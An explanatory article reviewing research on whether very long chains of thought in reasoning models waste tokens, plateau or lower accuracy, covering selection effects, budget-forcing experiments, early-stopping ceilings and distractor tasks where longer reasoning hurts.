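# Accuracy Loss in Very Long Language-Model Reasoning

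## What does it mean for long reasoning to lose accuracy?

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Writing more usually helps. *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, credits long written reasoning with much of the success of two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, in mathematics and programming. But past some length, a model may gain nothing from writing more, and sometimes its answers get worse. Researchers disagree about how often that happens, what causes it, and whether better training would prevent it.

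### How a model reasons in writing

A language model produces text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) write the probability of the next token as π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where x is the question and the y's are the tokens of the reply so far. The model's earlier sentences, including mistaken ones, therefore help determine what it writes next. The model ordinarily cannot delete a mistake and can only correct it later in the text.

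The context window is the largest number of tokens, question and reply together, that the model can take in at once.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Chen and colleagues describe a short chain as a nearly straight path through a small number of steps, with little or no return to earlier ones. In a long chain, the model can take many more steps, branch into alternatives, and go back to check and replace earlier steps. A good part of a 20,000-token chain may therefore be exploration and checking, and the whole chain is rarely a single calculation.

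Developers teach models to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem whose answer is known, a program checks the final answer, and correct attempts earn a reward. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in rewarded attempts more probable. The basic form of this method does not grade the intermediate steps, so a rambling chain of thousands of tokens that reaches the right answer earns the same reward as a direct one, unless the designers make the reward depend on length.

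Every attempt in training also has a maximum length, the training cap. The program cuts off an attempt that reaches the cap, and an attempt without an answer receives no reward. Yeo and colleagues point out that the cap therefore acts as an implicit penalty on length, even when the reward contains no term for it. A separate limit, the test budget, is the most tokens a model may write when people use or evaluate it. If the test budget is above the training cap, the model can reach lengths it never practiced in training, and continued improvement at those lengths is called length extrapolation.

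To study the effect of length, experimenters need a way to control it. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called budget forcing. To shorten a chain, the program inserts the marker that ends the thinking phase, and the model has to give its best current answer. To prolong a chain, the program blocks that marker when the model tries to write it and adds "Wait" instead. In the paper's example, a model counting the letter r in "raspberry" arrives at 2 and is about to finish. After the inserted "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and answers 3. Because "Wait" also suggests that something may be wrong, a chain prolonged this way may differ from one that the model would have continued by itself.

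### Serial and parallel reasoning

Test-time scaling is the rise in accuracy that comes from using more computation to run a model. In serial reasoning, the computation goes into one long chain in which each step builds on earlier ones. In parallel reasoning, the model makes many independent attempts, say 64, and a program takes the most common answer or one that a checker accepts.

Parallel attempts work well when a single attempt has a fair chance of success. With a checker, only one of the 64 attempts has to be correct, and a vote can find an answer that individual attempts often miss. Parallel attempts help much less when a problem takes more steps than any one attempt contains.

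*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress on many important problems requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. It uses Sudoku as an example. A solver can fill many blanks independently in an easy puzzle, but in a hard one each blank depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as a single hard puzzle, but extra people speed up only the stack. The paper calls the stack "wide" and the hard puzzle "deep".

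Repeated squaring is a small example of a deep computation. Starting with 5, each step squares the current number, divides by 3,233 and keeps the remainder, which gives 5, 25, 625, 2,665, 2,557, 1,123. Many people could split the work of one squaring, but they could not begin the next until it was finished. Anyone who knows that 3,233 is 53 × 61 has a shortcut, but no shortcut is known when the divisor is too large for anyone to factor. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, list iterated squaring among the tasks that theorists conjecture to be inherently serial. Because each step depends on the one before, an error in the third squaring will normally spoil every number after it.

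Complexity theory makes the distinction between parallel and serial problems precise by modeling a computation as a circuit of simple logic gates. The circuit's depth is the number of stages that must happen in order, and its width is the number of gates that can work at the same time. Liu and colleagues count a problem as parallel if it is in the class TC, meaning that circuits can solve it with width polynomial in the size of the input and depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of that size. Problems outside TC are inherently serial. The standard candidate is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a given circuit on given inputs. It is easy to solve by working through the gates one after another, but there seems to be no way to skip ahead in general.

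Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A harder problem does not make the network deeper, so a single pass cannot solve inherently serial problems in general. A chain of thought gets around this limit because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything a circuit of T gates can if it writes T intermediate steps, and that its internal vectors need to grow only with the logarithm of the input length. But the chain has to grow quickly enough as the input gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, find that a chain that grows only as the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input length adds more on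 inherently sequential problems.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge limits to the serial scaling hypothesis. It relies on the widely held but unproven assumption that some problems solvable in polynomial time lie outside TC. It concerns the general case, so instances encountered in practice may still have parallel shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough. For problems that require exponentially growing computation, the total amount of work is likely to become an obstacle before the need to do it in sequence does. The hypothesis gives a reason to want long chains but doesn't guarantee that a real model can use them.

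### Waste, plateau and decline

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), another survey, describes the relationship between a model's accuracy on some kind of task and the length of its reasoning as an inverted U, in which accuracy rises, peaks and then declines as chains become excessively long. This description is common, but Chen and colleagues cite work that found no significant correlation between length and accuracy.

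Some of the confusion comes from the word "overthinking." Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, use it for continued reasoning that is either ineffective or harmful, and many other authors use it as broadly. The word can refer to at least three different conditions.

Reasoning is wasteful when it uses extra tokens without changing the answer. For example, a model might work out that 17 × 24 = 408 in 100 tokens, then use another 900 confirming the result by other methods. Stopping after the first 100 would have saved nine tenths of the tokens and given the same answer.

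Accuracy plateaus when longer reasoning stops improving it. Suppose a model solves 60 out of 100 problems with a test budget of 8,000 tokens, and still solves 60 with 16,000 or 32,000. The other 40 remain unsolved however long the model works on them. Shorter chains would save money here too, but it matters more that extra reasoning stopped helping while there were still problems to solve.

In a real decline, the same model might solve 60 of 100 problems with 16,000 tokens of reasoning but only 55 of those 100 with 32,000. The additional reasoning lowers accuracy, so stopping earlier would raise the score. Researchers call this pattern inverse scaling.

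An average accuracy curve can hide all of this. Between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, a model might lose five answers it had right and correct five it had wrong, and the curve would stay flat at 60. A curve can also fall without any answer getting worse if it averages only over the chains still running at each length, because the easy problems finish early and drop out, as Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) show in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*.

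Guan and colleagues offer a way to put separate numbers on waste and decline. They cut a finished chain at many points, have the model answer several times from each cut, and record the share of correct answers. They then find the earliest point at which this share reaches its maximum. Two measures follow:

- Overthinking Ratio = 1 − (tokens up to that point ÷ tokens in the whole chain)
- Accuracy Degradation = accuracy at that point − accuracy at the end of the chain

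If a chain of 10,000 tokens first reaches its best accuracy, 90%, after 4,000 tokens and ends at 85%, its Overthinking Ratio is 60% and its Accuracy Degradation is 5 percentage points.

Both measures need careful interpretation. Accuracy Degradation can never be negative, because the best stopping point is chosen in hindsight. It measures the gain available to someone who knew exactly where to stop, not the average effect of reasoning longer. Chance variation in the sampled answers also tends to inflate it, because the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high by chance. On problems the model never solves, accuracy is zero at every cut, so the earliest "best" point comes before any reasoning and the Overthinking Ratio treats the whole chain as excess. The ratio can therefore be high both when the model cannot solve a problem and when it needlessly double-checks its answer.

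Reasoning after the first answer can still be useful, because that answer may be wrong and the model has no answer key. *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering the reasoning of models, separates later reasoning that is useless from later reasoning that corrects a wrong answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) similarly distinguishes the minimum reasoning a question requires from how reasoning beyond that minimum affects correctness.

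Evidence that models could have stopped sooner with the same result shows only that the extra reasoning used unnecessary computation. An accuracy curve that levels off shows a limit on useful length, beyond which more tokens no longer raise accuracy for a given model and kind of task. To show that longer reasoning itself does harm, a study must find lower accuracy at the greater length on the same problems, and preferably on the same chains.

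### Fundamental or trainable?

The central question is whether plateaus and declines are fundamental to step-by-step reasoning in language models or can be removed by training. The answer determines how much computation anyone can usefully apply to one problem. Suppose a model's useful length on some task is 50,000 tokens. A laboratory with a million times the computing power can run a million such chains side by side, but it cannot turn them into one good chain of 50 billion tokens. That may not matter for a wide problem, but a deep problem could be out of reach unless the laboratory finds a way to hand results from one chain to the next. The combined process would then be serial again, and mistakes could carry over between chains.

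The accuracy of long reasoning may have a fundamental limit, because every token depends on the text before it, including any errors, and a longer chain has more chances for error. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes errors to the limited capacity of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier text.

Training may also contribute to the loss of accuracy. Models get no practice at reasoning beyond the training cap, and a reward for the final answer alone gives them little direct guidance on how to organise a long piece of work. A model that notices its mistakes can also correct them, so errors need not accumulate. The theorem of Li and colleagues removes one possible obstacle by showing that suitable parameters exist for arbitrarily long computations, but it does not show whether training will find them or how often a trained model will make mistakes while carrying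 out the steps.

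## Does thinking longer cause wrong answers?

Longer chains of thought end in wrong answers more often than shorter ones do. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave 560 mathematics problems to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and let each chain run until the model ended it. Accuracy was 71.9% for chains shorter than 4,000 tokens and 44.7% for chains longer than 12,000. But hard problems lead to both long chains and wrong answers, so the same pattern would appear even if longer reasoning never turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

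### The selection problem

The same difficulty affects curves that track accuracy as chains grow. Experimenters usually draw these curves by interrupting every unfinished chain at a series of lengths, making the model answer, and averaging the results at each length. Zhou, Rong and Lin illustrate the problem with four chains. At the first interruption, three of the four give correct answers, so accuracy is 75%. Two of the correct chains then finish. At the next interruption, only one correct chain and one wrong chain are still running, so accuracy falls to 50% even though no answer has changed.

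Comparing reasoning chains on the same problem controls for problem difficulty, but it does not remove all selection effects. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an early study of how R1 reasons, sampled 50 chains for each of 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and sorted each problem's chains into five groups by length. On many problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. The paper called the best range a "sweet spot". Multiplying numbers with 7 to 11 digits gave a similar curve, while R1 was nearly always right on smaller numbers and nearly always wrong on those with more than 12 digits.

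*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* proposes two explanations for its curve of accuracy against reasoning length. One is that the model gets stuck in a fruitless search. For example, it might make a mistake in the first 500 tokens, later notice a contradiction, and spend 10,000 tokens looking for the cause. Such attempts will be long and often wrong, but the mistake came before the extra reasoning. The other explanation is that R1 finds the right answer, checks it, and wrongly rejects it. Further reasoning causes the error only in the second case, and sorting finished chains by length cannot distinguish the two. The paper warns against reading its result as evidence against test-time scaling.

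### The value of stopping

To separate harm from selection, Zhou, Rong and Lin compare two probabilities at the same point of the same chain. Stop-now accuracy is the chance that the answer is correct if the model has to answer at that point. Final accuracy is the chance that the answer is correct if the model continues until it stops by itself or reaches its test budget. (The paper's own names for them are "commitment" and "verdict".)

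Write Sₜ for stop-now accuracy after t steps and Fₜ for final accuracy as estimated at the same moment. Stopping gives the better answer, on average, when Sₜ is larger than Fₜ, and the expected gain is Sₜ − Fₜ. When the chain ends, the current answer becomes the final answer, so the two quantities must meet. The gap between them is therefore all the change in stop-now accuracy still to come:

Fₜ − Sₜ = the expected sum of all later changes in stop-now accuracy

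Suppose a model would answer correctly 80% of the time if it stopped reasoning now. If it continues, the next stretch of reasoning lowers its accuracy by 10 points on average, and a later check restores 4. Its final accuracy is then 74%, 6 points lower than if it had stopped.

Many researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal state whether a chain will end correctly. Two chains can each have a 50% chance of ending correctly even though, if stopped now, one would be correct 75% of the time and the other 25%. Stopping would raise the first chain's accuracy by 25 points and lower the second's by 25, but the probe gives both the same score. Tracking the score over time also doesn't show whether further reasoning is helping or hurting, because an accurate forecast of the final result has no predictable trend. If a forecaster expected a forecast of 70%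 to drop to 60% after another thousand tokens, the forecast should already have been 60%.

The second part of the framework deals with the falling curve. Take two lengths, a shorter and a longer one. The change in average accuracy among running chains between them is exactly the sum of two terms:

- **Change within chains:** among chains that reach the longer length, their accuracy at the longer length minus their accuracy at the shorter one.
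- **Change in which chains remain:** accuracy at the shorter length among the chains that will reach the longer one, minus accuracy at the shorter length among all chains running then.

In the four-chain example, the change within chains is 0. The two surviving chains were 50% correct at the first interruption, compared with 75% for all four, so selection accounts for the entire 25-point drop.

### How often models lose a correct answer

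Zhou, Rong and Lin applied this to small reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems graded from level 1 to level 5. Their two main models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (1.5B and 7B), were trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Each reasoning chain could run to 4,096 tokens. Every 512 tokens, the researchers copied the chain, ended the reasoning in the copy and asked for an answer, while the original chain continued undisturbed.

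Both models showed the familiar fall in accuracy after about 2,000 tokens. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among chains still running dropped by 8.3 points for the 1.5B model and 4.4 points for the 7B model. The answers within those chains improved over the same stretch, by 8.5 points (95% interval 2.1 to 14.5) and 20.0 points (12.6 to 27.9), respectively. Accuracy still fell because of selection: the chains that finished early were mostly correct, and losing them lowered the average more than the improvement raised it. The other models in the study showed the same pattern.

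| Model | Change among running chains | Change within chains | Change in which chains remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

*Percentage points on MATH-500, from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The 7B row covers levels 4 and 5 only, the others levels 3 to 5.*

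Many correct answers could still have become wrong despite a net improvement, so a second experiment measured these losses directly. For each of the 1.5B model's chains, the authors took the first interruption at or before 2,048 tokens that gave a correct answer. This produced 379 starting points, chosen without regard to how the chains ended. The authors then ran four fresh continuations from each. Accuracy at the starting points was 100% by construction, so continuing could not raise it. It fell by 3.6 percentage points on average (2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 starting points, all four continuations kept the correct answer.

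The losses were concentrated in a small number of problems, which seem to produce the error repeatedly. At the 12 points whose original chains had ended wrong, new continuations kept the answer only 47.9% of the time, against 98.0% at the other points. Across eight new chains on each of 367 problems, the ten worst problems produced 40% of all the chains that were correct early and wrong at the end.

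In 100 of those 2,936 new chains, the model gave a correct answer by 2,048 tokens but ended with a wrong one. In 249, it gave no correct answer at any interruption up to that point but ended with a correct one. For this model, longer reasoning gained about two and a half times as many correct answers as it lost.

Many of the lost answers may come from the model failing to finish rather than switching to a wrong answer. In an earlier run from the 12 bad points, the chains continued for 4,096 more tokens with no forced answer at the end. The model reached the limit without answering in 76% of those continuations, compared with 7% in a control group. In these cases, it had been able to give the right answer when interrupted but then failed to finish, which calls for a different remedy from settling firmly on a wrong answer.

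Another experiment tested whether the model could be misled. At 90 of the points where it had a correct answer, a sentence was inserted into its reasoning that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately, the model was correct only 32.2% of the time and usually repeated the planted answer. When allowed to continue, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the inserted sentence (94.4%). So a chain of reasoning can recover from an error, and an answer extracted right after the error is a poor predictor of the final one.

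These results cover only mathematics and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Nearly all the runs had a budget of 4,096 tokens. In the one run with a budget of 16,384 tokens, accuracy among chains still running fell by 28.6 points from 4,096 tokens on. Selection accounted for −36.5 points and change within chains for +7.9, but the interval for the latter runs from −4.4 to +21.8, so the reasoning may have helped, had no effect or done some harm. The share of chains that lost an early correct answer was 3.3%, against 2.5% when the same chains were cut at 4,096 tokens. In a test on AIME problems, no chain lost an early correct answer, but only 12 of the 120 chains had one, so the test had little power. Results may differ in other subjects, and researchers at Anthropic have found tasks on which models do worse as they reason longer.

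### Evidence from interrupted chains

Guan and colleagues report much larger losses. They tested six models with up to 32 billion parameters on 963 questions and sampled 16 chains per question, with up to 32,768 tokens of reasoning each. They divided every chain into steps of about 256 tokens and drew 16 answers at each stopping point. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after the point of highest accuracy, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 points below that peak. The loss varied greatly by subject:

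- 1.83 points on MATH-500
- 4.88 points on AIME problems
- 12.42 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems
- 16.98 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each

Because this design follows individual chains, the loss cannot come from easy problems dropping out, but choosing the peak in hindsight can greatly inflate it. If the model's true accuracy is 50% at every step of a 30-step chain, and each step is measured with 16 answers, the measurements will typically be off by about 12 points. The highest of the 30 will be around 75%, so the method will report a loss of about 25 points even though accuracy never changed. When true accuracy is near 100%, the measured peak can barely exceed it, so this error is very small.

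The paper's own checks show that its estimate of the loss is inflated. The average loss fell from 11.07 points with 4 answers per stopping point to 9.87 with 8, 9.34 with 12 and 9.03 with 16, the most available, and it was still shrinking at that point. Choosing the peak with half of the sampled answers and measuring the loss with the other half would be better.

The loss on MATH-500 is 1.83 points, close to what Zhou, Rong and Lin found perfect stopping could recover. Models are usually sure of their answers on this benchmark, and the error should be smallest there. The two studies therefore disagree less than it appears from their headline figures. It is still unclear how much of the larger loss in science and programming is real.

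*Thinking Past the Answer* gives the most dramatic figures. Its authors forced an answer after every line of a chain, and also before any reasoning. They then compared the model's ordinary final answers with a perfect rule that stops the first time a correct answer appears:

| Model and test | Before any reasoning | Ordinary final answer | Stop at first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
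| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

This measurement, also made within chains, shows that correct answers often appear and then disappear. But the rule counts any correct answer, even a lucky or momentary one. Someone who guessed five times independently on a four-option question would pick the right option at least once 76% of the time. Successive answers from one chain are far from independent, so the effect is weaker in practice, but Qwen3's chains on GPQA averaged 125 lines, which left many chances for a lucky answer. The rule also counts a model that switches between two options, one of them correct, even if it never settles on the correct one.

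The authors argue that luck is not the main explanation. In their tests of models that reason about images, a correct answer was followed by a wrong final one in 24% of the solved open-ended questions, against 11% for multiple choice. If guessing were responsible, the rate should have been higher for multiple choice. This is a fair point, and lucky guesses are also a poor explanation for the AIME results, since an answer there can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Still, a correct number can appear in a reasoning chain as one of several candidates, before the model has any good reason to prefer it.

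For the image tasks, the authors had another language model classify the errors in 4,842 chains that lost a correct answer. Most were logical errors or misreadings of the image. Calculation errors were never the largest group for any model on any test.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, interrupted chains from five reasoning models at random positions, which avoids choosing the best point in hindsight. They sampled eight answers at each position, using questions on mathematics, science, programming and factual knowledge. Correctness generally improved as the reasoning went on, but some later drops were larger than random variation in the answers could explain. This partly supports both sides, because models do lose correct answers within a chain but still gain overall from continuing.

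### Evidence from prolonged chains

Other experiments make a model continue reasoning after it has tried to stop. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this to three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters by adding the word "Wait", a method called budget forcing.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the 1.5B model got 82.2% right when it stopped by itself, after 385 tokens on average. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens with a few added "Waits", then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens with many more. On MATH-500, the model scored 83.2% at its natural length of 2,657 tokens, gained 1.5 points by 4,983 tokens, and dropped to 78.3% by 16,109.

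Selection cannot explain this decline, because the program prolonged the chains for every problem and none dropped out. Forcing the chains to continue caused the harm. By 16,000 tokens, the 1.5B model had written about 40 times as much as it normally would on a school problem, with a repeated suggestion that something might be wrong. The experiment shows that a model can't turn arbitrary extra tokens into better answers, but it didn't test cases where a model reasons for 16,000 tokens because the problem requires it.

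Ghosal and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to the growing variety of the model's answers. They sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is zero when all the answers are the same and grows as they vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as chains grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

A simple mathematical model shows how spread alone could first help and then hurt. Picture answers as points on a line, scattered in a bell curve around an average that lies at distance d from the correct answer. The reward is another bell curve, centered on the correct answer. If V is the sum of the variances of the two curves, the expected reward is

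(1 ÷ √(2πV)) × exp(−d² ÷ 2V)

This expression increases with V until V equals d², then decreases. When the answers cluster tightly around a wrong value, some scatter brings a few of them closer to the correct one, but too much spreads them over values that receive no reward.

The authors conclude that the early gains from "Wait" are largely an illusion produced by randomness rather than better reasoning. Their mathematical model cannot establish this, because it holds d fixed and so assumes that further reasoning never moves the average answer toward the truth. The measured entropy does fit their account of the later decline, and so does the success of a simple alternative. When they used about 16,000 tokens on independent attempts and took the most common answer, accuracy on GSM8K was 10.1 points above the natural level instead of about 12 points below it.

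*When More Thinking Hurts* tested two 32-billion-parameter models, R1 and s1-32B, on 60 AIME problems at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. R1's accuracy peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and was 54.9% with 16,000. The corresponding figures for s1-32B were 47.6% and 45.8%. Budget forcing cut some reasoning chains short and prolonged others, so an answer that changes between two budgets may reflect ordinary reasoning in one problem and forced reasoning in another.

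The paper's main evidence for harm is a count of answers that changed. From about 7,000 tokens on, changes from correct to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to correct. The authors read 80 of the harmful changes and judged that in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In one counting problem it had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, then began to worry about overcounting and had moved to 198 by 8,000. (Models can also abandon a correct approach before it has produced any answer, which is a separate failure.)

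The published numbers are hard to reconcile. A drop of 0.9 points on 60 problems is about half a problem, yet the paper reports one deterministic answer per problem at each budget. The larger discrepancy is in the counts of helpful changes, which each add one solved problem, and harmful changes, which each remove one. From 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the paper counts 43 helpful and 61 harmful changes, which would mean 18 fewer solved problems out of 60, or a loss of 30 points. But the accuracy it reports rises from 53.8% to 54.9%. The examples may well show a real failure, but the counts can't be used to estimate how common it is.

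The authors anticipated the objection that forcing caused the decline, so they compared the forced chains with 312 that passed 8,000 tokens naturally. Accuracy in the natural chains fell from 52.1% at 8,000 to 10,000 tokens to 47.3% at 12,000 to 16,000, a decline similar to that in the forced chains. But the natural chains are grouped by their final length, which reintroduces the selection problem. The authors note that 78% of the natural long chains came from the harder problems.

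### How much early stopping could gain

If models often reached correct answers and then changed them to wrong ones, stopping them at the right moment would raise accuracy. Zhou, Rong and Lin used the answer key to stop each chain at its best point, which gives the largest gain that early stopping could achieve in their setting. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5B model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7B model. The samples were small (110 and 80 chains), and the intervals include gains as large as 4.5 and 6.2 points.

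Guan and colleagues calculated higher ceilings for their wider range of tasks, where letting every chain run to its end gave 72.3% accuracy. Accuracy reached about 73% with a perfect choice between full reasoning and none for each question, about 76% with a perfect token limit shared by each question's 16 chains, and about 81% with a perfect stopping point for each chain. Picking lucky measurements inflates the last figure most, because it is based on only 16 answers per point. The gain of about 4 points from setting a token limit for each question is more believable because it averages over 256 answers.

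Stopping rules used in practice can't check against the correct answer, and they usually lower accuracy. Zhou, Rong and Lin replayed 44 rule settings on the 1.5B model's chains and 21 on the 7B model's, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Stopping once the model gave the same answer at two successive interruptions cut the 1.5B model's accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, a similar rule that required five unchanged answers in a row lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3% and raised the share of questions on which the model lost a correct answer from 10.1% to 18.4%. For most of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues examined, the main fault was stopping too early.

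More reasoning may still improve an answer that looks settled. In a side experiment, *VERS* tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 387 questions and found the point in each chain where the answer had stopped changing. Ending the reasoning there gave 49.4% accuracy, while letting it continue gave 53.2%. Most individual checks made no difference. When the answer was already right before the model expressed a doubt, it was unchanged after the check in 97% of cases. But the occasional check that corrected a wrong answer was enough to raise overall accuracy.

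Stopping early is more promising as a way to save computation. Zhou, Rong and Lin's perfect stopping rule used 39% fewer tokens, and Guan and colleagues could match the accuracy of full reasoning with 35% of its token budget by using a perfect limit for each question.

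## On which tasks do models do worse when they think longer?

Longer reasoning lowers accuracy most clearly on easy questions padded with misleading information. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built such questions for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* and tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on them. On standard math and science tests, newer models mostly do better when users set them to reason more, although accuracy still falls on a few tasks.

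### Trivial and unanswerable questions

Early work on overthinking found wasted tokens but no loss of accuracy. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, December 2024) compared the token use and accuracy of reasoning models and ordinary language models on simple arithmetic. The reasoning models wrote far more, with a minimal gain in accuracy. They tended to get the answer right on the first try and then solve the problem again by other methods.

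That waste persists in current models. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that, on tasks a model solved at all of its reasoning settings, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

Reasoning models handle unanswerable questions worse than ordinary models do. In *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted a necessary fact from mathematics problems, as if someone asked what six apples cost without giving a price. Reasoning models wrote much longer replies to these problems than to intact ones, while ordinary models replied briefly and more often pointed out that the problem was unanswerable. Because this compares different kinds of model, it doesn't show that a given reasoning model would have noticed more of the missing facts if it had written less.

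### Two ways to vary the length

Gema and colleagues compared short and long reasoning within the same model, using two designs. In the first, they instructed the model to use all of a set budget, such as 1,024 or 16,384 tokens. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high levels instead. They ran every question three times at each budget and compared average accuracy across budgets. The models followed the instructions only loosely, but they wrote more when the budget was larger.

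In the second design, the models determined the length themselves. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers ranked the five replies from shortest to longest. They then averaged accuracy separately for the shortest replies, the second shortest, and so on. Each rank includes one reply to every question, so hard questions cannot be overrepresented among the long replies.

### Counting with distractors

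The counting questions mention two objects, add one to five irrelevant statements and ask for the total, which is always 2. One of them, slightly reworded, goes like this:

*You have a board game and a video game, but don't know which ones. There is a 13% chance that they come from abroad. A friend thinks it very unlikely that you own more than 38 games. There is a 61% chance that this friend gave you the board game and a friend of the friend gave you the video game. Your friend also thinks the number of games is very likely divisible by 2. How many games do you have?*

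With thinking turned off, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 thinking tokens, it correctly wrote several times that the question simply describes two games, but it kept returning to the percentages and treating them as clues. It eventually multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26, which is even and below 38.

The study had 2,500 questions with mathematical distractors like these and 2,500 with snippets of Python code. As the requested reasoning budget grew, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% on the mathematical set, and to about 80% on the code set. DeepSeek R1 had the largest fall, but only when it chose its own reasoning length. With five mathematical distractors, its accuracy was 70% in its shortest replies and 30% in its longest.

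OpenAI's o3 stayed nearly perfect on the mathematical distractors at every requested reasoning level. With code distractors, its accuracy improved at higher levels but remained below Opus 4's, even after Opus 4's accuracy had declined.

Another 812 questions imitated famous puzzles and exposed a different weakness. One gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, and then asks how many rooms there are. The models began applying the paradox's solution. Adding irrelevant statements to these questions made o3 more accurate, apparently because the statements hid the resemblance to the famous puzzles. Gema and colleagues conclude that Claude models are prone to distraction, while OpenAI's models resist distractors but rely too much on familiar framings.

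### Predicting grades

Another task used real survey data. The model had to predict a student's grade on a scale of 0 to 10 from their stress level, gender, and daily hours of study, sleep, exercise and social life. In this data, hours of study correlate most strongly with the grade, at 0.73.

One student studied 6.2 hours a day, slept 6.4 and exercised for 9, and had a grade of 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. Its longer reasoning increasingly treated the exercise and lack of sleep as problems. Across the 500 test students, its predictions correlated less with study hours and more with sleep and stress as the budget grew. This is the third failure the paper lists, in which a model replaces a sensible first guess with a plausible but wrong theory. However, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning, and several models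 showed no clear trend.

Worked examples largely fixed the problem. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, predictions improved and no longer got worse with longer reasoning, except in OpenAI's o3-mini. The models searched the examples for the most similar student and started from that student's grade. This worked only when the examples came from the same group as the student whose grade was being predicted. The typical error was then 0.2 to 0.25 grade points, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 at every reasoning length when the examples came from a different group.

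### Logic puzzles and the role of confusion

The two designs give the most different results on logic grid puzzles, in which a model uses dozens of clues to work out which person in a row has which hobby, flower, sport and so on. By the paper's estimate, the largest of the 200 puzzles takes about 6,400 tokens if nothing goes wrong, well within the limit of 16,000. (Puzzles too large for any model to carry out all the steps are a separate problem.) At natural length, all nine models were less accurate in their longer replies. With requested budgets, the three Claude models and o3-mini generally improved as the budget grew.

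| Task | Larger requested budget | Longer replies at natural length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Claude models fall; o4-mini, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B rise; others show little or no trend | Claude models, o4-mini, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and R1 fall |
| Counting, code distractors | Claude models fall; OpenAI models rise | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 fall; little change in most others |
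| Grades, no examples | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 get worse; Qwen3-32B gets better | Only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly get worse |
| Logic grid puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini rise; most others show no clear trend | All nine models fall |

*Main trends reported by Gema and colleagues. The paper contradicts itself on R1's logic puzzles with requested budgets: the main text reports a pronounced fall and the appendix a flat or noisy trend.*

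Confusion could explain the drops in accuracy at natural length, since a model that is already stuck may both write more and get the answer wrong. Ranking replies to the same question doesn't rule out this explanation, which is the same selection problem as before.

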